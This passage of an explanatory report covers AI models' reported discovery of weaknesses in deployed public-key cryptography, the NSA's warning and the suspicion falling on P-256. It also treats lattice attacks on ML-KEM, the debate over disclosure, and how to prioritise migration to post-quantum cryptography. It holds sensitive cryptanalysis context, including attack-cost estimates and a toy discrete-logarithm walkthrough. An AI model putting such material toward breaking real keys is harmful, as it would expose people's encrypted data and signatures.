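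The history Drake describes is only partly reassuring to attackers. An 800-fold speed-up, like the one Mythos Preview found for seven-round AES, would reduce 2^1000 operations only to about 2^990. To match the earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512, attackers would have to cut P from at least 16 to about 2, shrinking the exponent by a factor of seven or more. The attack on HAWK cut the exponent for the main search by slightly less than half, from 132 to 75.

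### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future. It doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards at the sizes in use or only improve an attack that remains infeasible. Meanwhile, it recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Waiting would leave people with RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer operations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a paper published on 23 November used AI-assisted optimisation to make the quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient.

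The group also advises adopters to choose the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM this means a higher rank, which helps against both the old attacks and the new one. Ryan recommends that existing users do nothing for now, because mistakes made while rushing to change keys or algorithms are a greater danger than this attack.

Another recommendation is to use hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Many connections already pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, which protects them if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. This pairing wouldn't help against an improved version of Anthropic's attack, because any quantum computer able to run that attack could also break the elliptic-curve method. To protect against it, the second scheme must also be post-quantum and rely on different mathematics from ML-KEM.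 NIST has already selected one candidate, HQC, which uses error-correcting codes. The review group wants NIST and other standards bodies to prioritize more such alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

Finally, the group wants engineers to design systems with algorithms they can replace quickly. This is hard when every application and device ships with its own cryptographic code, as the company QuSecure pointed out to MeriTalk, because an organisation then has to update each one separately. US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. If they make the algorithms replaceable during that work, most systems would need only another software update if a better lattice attack appeared in 2032. Otherwise, agencies might have to repeat much of the migration.

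## The undisclosed weaknesses behind the NSA's warning

On 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in use today. The NSA spies on foreign communications and sets the rules for protecting the US government's most sensitive systems. Neither the agency nor the companies have published the method or named the algorithms, so outsiders must infer what happened from official statements, press reports and the behaviour of companies that may know more.

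### From a rumour to a confirmation

According to thezvi, much of the early talk came from a misreading of Scott Aaronson. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some of them would break deployed systems. People soon repeated this prediction as news, and one version of the rumour was that AI had cracked RSA-2048. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security executive Nicholas DiCola guesses that this rumour prompted the NSA's warning, but the agency gave a different reason.

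The NSA (2026) told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called this, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office (ONCD) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the calmer *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which describes no "immediate and widespread threat".

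That evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance, Arab News reports. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed. He called the matter "a big deal" and said the details would have to wait.

On 3 December, Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used kind of elliptic-curve key. The next day, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had proved P = BQP. If true, ordinary computers could efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can, and so could break both RSA and elliptic curves. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by as much as 22% before OpenAI's chief research officer denied the claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026).

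On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The next day, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NSA had briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

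The remaining claims are less certain. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* explains what the company assumes, although nobody has told it the details. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) collects the public clues and adds a theory.

| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Stated officially | OpenAI and Anthropic |
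| The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Stated officially | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The discovery is new and valid | Stated officially | Whitehouse, quoted by Constantin |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Reported from unnamed sources | Axios, relayed by Freedom Bunker |
| The government asked for a pause in the research | Reported from unnamed sources | The New York Times and Axios, relayed by Freedom Bunker |
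| The discovery doesn't affect RSA | Reported in the press | The Financial Times, cited by Wang |
| The attack runs on ordinary computers | Understood, without official details | Mozilla |
| The discovery weakens 256-bit elliptic curves | Inferred | Wang and others |
| A well-funded state could already break a key | Assumed as a precaution | Mozilla |
| The NSA has known about the weakness since 2015 | Speculation | Wang |

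### How elliptic-curve keys work

An elliptic curve is the set of points whose coordinates fit an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers use whole numbers and keep only the remainder on division by a prime. With the prime 17, this curve has 18 points, plus an extra one that acts as zero. A fixed rule combines any two points into a third, so you can add a point to itself again and again. Starting from (5, 1):

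- 2 × (5, 1) = (6, 3)
- 3 × (5, 1) = (10, 6)
- 4 × (5, 1) = (3, 1)
- 7 × (5, 1) = (0, 6)

If the private key is 7, the public key is the point (0, 6). An attacker knows (5, 1) and (0, 6) and has to work out the private key from them. This is the discrete logarithm problem. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) explains that the signature scheme is secure only as long as this problem is hard.

P-256 has about 2^256 points. The owner can compute the public key in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling. An attacker using the best general method needs about 2^128 steps, the square root of the number of points. The method saves steps by using a table, much like the meet-in-the-middle attack on AES. On a curve with a million points, the attacker stores the first 1,000 multiples of the starting point, then moves back from the public key in jumps of 1,000 until reaching a point in the table. For P-384,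 a larger curve, the same method takes about 2^192 steps.

Elliptic-curve keys can be short because no good shortcut for breaking them is known. *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* (Bernstein, 2025) describes how index calculus, a family of methods that includes the number field sieve, has kept getting faster since 1976 at computing discrete logarithms in other number systems. These methods rely on small primes, which have no obvious counterpart among the points on a curve. Victor Miller, who introduced elliptic-curve cryptography in 1986, argued that index calculus was unlikely to work on curves. A 256-bit curve is therefore supposed to be as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

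That argument never covered every curve. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* recounts that safe curves were a research subject partly because mathematicians had found special classes of curves where computing discrete logarithms takes noticeably fewer steps than the square root of the group's size. The new question is whether AI has found a shortcut for the curves in common use.

### Why suspicion fell on 256-bit curves

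The NSA's advisory tells operators who can't yet use post-quantum algorithms to fall back on an older list, CNSA 1.0. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the agency also wants them to remove weaker elliptic-curve options. The 2015 list allows the P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, but it doesn't include P-256 or Curve25519, two common 256-bit curves. If the NSA still considers the list good enough for the interim, the discoveries presumably don't break P-384 or RSA-3072.

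This is weak evidence by itself. The list is eleven years old, so P-256 would be missing from it regardless of what AI found in 2026. RSA-2048 is missing too, so the list could equally be taken as evidence of a weakness in RSA.

The sizes do favour elliptic curves as the explanation. Moving from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072 raises the security level only from 112 to 128 bits, which makes an attack about 65,000 times harder. If a new factoring method had put RSA-2048 within reach, the NSA would be taking a large risk by recommending RSA-3072. Moving from P-256 to P-384 adds 64 bits of security. If a new attack cut the exponent in the number of steps by three eighths on every curve, breaking P-256 would take 2^80 steps instead of 2^128, and breaking P-384 would take 2^120 instead of 2^192. A billion machines each doing a trillion steps a second would need 20 minutes to break P-256 and 42 million years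 to break P-384.

The browser makers' reaction is better evidence, because they don't have to follow the NSA's list. Wang reports that Chrome is dropping P-256 certificates. Firefox will prefer P-384 to both P-256 and Curve25519 whenever a website doesn't support post-quantum encryption. Mozilla had to guess what the weaknesses were, but Google may not have, since according to Axios it had reported progress of its own to the NSA.

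It is less clear that RSA is safe. Mozilla lists RSA-2048 among its weaker algorithms, and Prince told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That advice may have been only caution, since both need replacing anyway. The evidence so far suggests that AI companies did find something, as the RSA-2048 rumour claimed, but probably not what the rumour described.

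Some relevant research is public. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an October preprint from Bochum with an algorithm that computes elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in less than exponential time on ordinary computers. It doesn't estimate how much computation an attack on P-256 would take, and nobody has publicly used the algorithm to recover a key. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic found the same method.

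### Did the NSA already know?

Wang suspects that the AI models rediscovered something the NSA had known for at least eleven years. The agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 and advised vendors who still used RSA not to spend much on switching to elliptic curves. It later opposed hybrids that combine elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms. Wang also asks how the NSA could be confident about P-384 only weeks after learning of a new attack.

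The extra 64 bits may be enough to explain that confidence. In 2015, the NSA gave quantum computers as its reason for not recommending a move to elliptic curves, and said old RSA systems would be around longer than it had planned. Wang points out that quantum computers also threaten RSA, so the official explanation isn't entirely satisfying. But Whitehouse called the discovery new, and there is no direct evidence for the theory.

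An older suspicion is that the NSA planted a weakness in P-256 itself. In the 1990s, the agency supplied the random-looking number, or seed, used to generate the curve, but didn't explain where it came from. In October 2026, an internal Claude model traced the seed to an ordinary random number generator that someone had started on 16 August 1997, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda says this rules out the best-known way of hiding a weakness in the curve, though one of the rules for choosing seeds remains unexplained.

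### A "significant threat" that isn't "immediate and widespread"

The NSA put its name to both phrases on the same day, and they are compatible because they describe different threats to different people. The "significant threat" includes quantum computers, and the warning was for national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems handle intelligence, weapons, military command and classified data. Foreign governments would pay a great deal to read this data, and some of it stays sensitive for decades.

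The joint statement, addressed to everyone, denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. The threat could still be immediate for a few targets, or reach everyone in a few years. Mozilla's cautious reading is that there is an "immediate but narrow threat", in which a state can break a few valuable keys.

If recovering one P-256 key cost $50 million, nobody would pay that to steal a shopper's card number, but a spy agency might pay it for a certificate authority's key. Using the key to forge certificates would still risk discovery, because browsers can require new certificates to appear in public logs.

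### "Enough computing power" and the request to pause

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

This could mean that they have an attack and know roughly what it would cost to run. Better code and hardware would then lower the cost, much as Lu cut the cost of sieving for RSA-260 about tenfold. It could also mean that the attack is incomplete and they expect more AI research to finish it, in which case the cost could drop suddenly or the research could fail. The published accounts don't show which is true. "Enough" also needs a number, because an attacker with unlimited computing power can break any key.

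The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and leave any follow-up to small teams in close contact with the agency. Axios reported a similar request that included Google. It isn't known which companies complied, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the companies' joint statement as a sign that they are still running tests. This reading is only partly convincing, because the companies defended testing what their models can do before release, and they could continue that testing but stop developing this particular attack. They also promised safeguards to keep even their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

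### Should the companies publish the method?

The best argument for secrecy is that there is no quick patch. When the PHP Foundation fixed its flaws in October, administrators could install the update the same day. Website owners can't switch to post-quantum certificates yet, because no publicly trusted authority issues them. Publishing the method now would give it to attackers long before defenders finished replacing the algorithm. After the PaperCut flaws became public, researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day.

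Keeping the attack secret helps only until others obtain it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves may try to steal such algorithms from the AI companies. Others may also find the attack themselves. Two companies found it separately, which suggests that finding it isn't extraordinarily hard for models at this level. AISI has measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models on narrow cyber tasks. Wang expects a Chinese model to find the same result within months to a year.

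Freedom Bunker quotes a social media user who says that the Chinese company MiniMax attacked eight rounds of ARADI, a cipher designed by the NSA, and published the code. The user calls this a break, but the full cipher has 16 rounds, so ARADI isn't broken. The post does suggest that Chinese labs are working on cryptanalysis and are willing to publish it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to fix. Mozilla is considering whether to move some Firefox components to P-384 or go straight to post-quantum algorithms, without knowing how much protection P-384 offers. The secrecy also requires people to trust the NSA. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard. This time its advice is easier to trust, because independent cryptographers at CIRG also recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography.

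The companies could prove more without revealing the method. Anyone can check a recovered elliptic-curve private key by multiplying the curve's starting point by it and comparing the result with the public key. The companies could therefore break a test key on a curve too small for real use but too large for known attacks, and publish only the key. This would confirm to rivals which problem is weak, but they can probably already infer that from the browser makers' changes. Withholding the method for some months is reasonable, but withholding the name of the algorithm is harder to justify.

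The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is an argument against the requested pause but not against keeping a finished attack secret, since a company can continue the research and still delay publication.

### How soon could AI break deployed encryption?

Aaronson gave no date for his prediction. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doesn't give one either, but he warns that most public-key encryption relies on a small number of hard problems. Green considers it "a very opinionated bet" that humans analysed those problems correctly, now that machines outperform people on long-unsolved mathematics.

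Migration deadlines give some idea of what organisations expect:

- OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will move critical systems sooner.
- DoW, the US defence department, requires all its systems to use post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2031, with some exceptions.
- The European Union wants to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030.
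- Britain's NCSC gives large organisations until 2035 to finish.

The two companies' deadline is the most informative because they know the attack. They would be unlikely to rush a difficult migration if they thought the danger was ten years away. But the deadline doesn't mean that they expect someone to break P-256 in mid-2027. They have other reasons to move early, since they are unusually attractive targets and can replace their own software faster than an army can replace its radios.

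### Which systems to change first

An organisation can set priorities without knowing the method, starting with how long each secret must be kept and how long the system protecting it will take to change. Both matter because spies can record encrypted messages now and keep them until they can break the encryption, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

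Suppose a clinic sends a patient's genetic test results in January 2027, using P-256 to agree on the encryption key, and an eavesdropper records the connection. If an attack on P-256 becomes affordable in 2032, the eavesdropper can recover the key and read the results. Switching to post-quantum encryption in 2029 would protect only what the clinic sent afterwards, so records sent during the two-year delay would still be exposed, and some of them would still matter in 2077.

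The periods in the table are invented but realistic, and each organisation is assumed to start work in January 2027. The last column adds together the time needed for the change and the life of the secret.

| Data | Secret must last | Time to change the system | Some recorded data stays sensitive until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test results | 50 years | 2 years | 2079 |
| Diplomatic messages | 30 years | 4 years | 2061 |
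| Card payments | 4 years | 1 month | 2031 |
| Merger talks | 2 years | 1 year | 2030 |

An affordable attack in 2032 would harm the clinic and the diplomats, but the recorded card numbers and merger plans would be worthless by then. The clinic and the diplomats should therefore start first. The website should still make its change now, since the work takes only a month. The NSA's advice is similar. According to UA.News' *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography*, the agency gives priority to quick changes that protect many systems, and puts critical systems ahead of isolated ones.

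The number of messages an attacker can read also depends on how often the keys change. Modern web connections normally use a fresh key each time, so an attacker has to break each one separately. At $1 million a key, a budget of $100 million would open only 100 connections. But if an email account uses the same encryption key for ten years, breaking that one key would expose ten years of encrypted email.

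For most websites, the remedy is to turn on the hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, which requires TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. About 52% of the secure connections that Firefox starts already have post-quantum protection, and many of the rest will get it once the website's server supports it. The public mostly just needs to install updates.

The risk to signatures has to be calculated differently, because a recorded signature gives an attacker nothing to decrypt. The risk lasts as long as a device trusts the old key. A car sold in 2027 might have a P-256 key built permanently into the chip that checks software updates. If attackers can recover the matching private key in 2035, they can sign malicious updates that the car will accept until its owner scraps it. The manufacturer can avoid this cheaply by choosing a different chip before the car goes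 on sale, but afterwards it may have to replace the hardware in every car.
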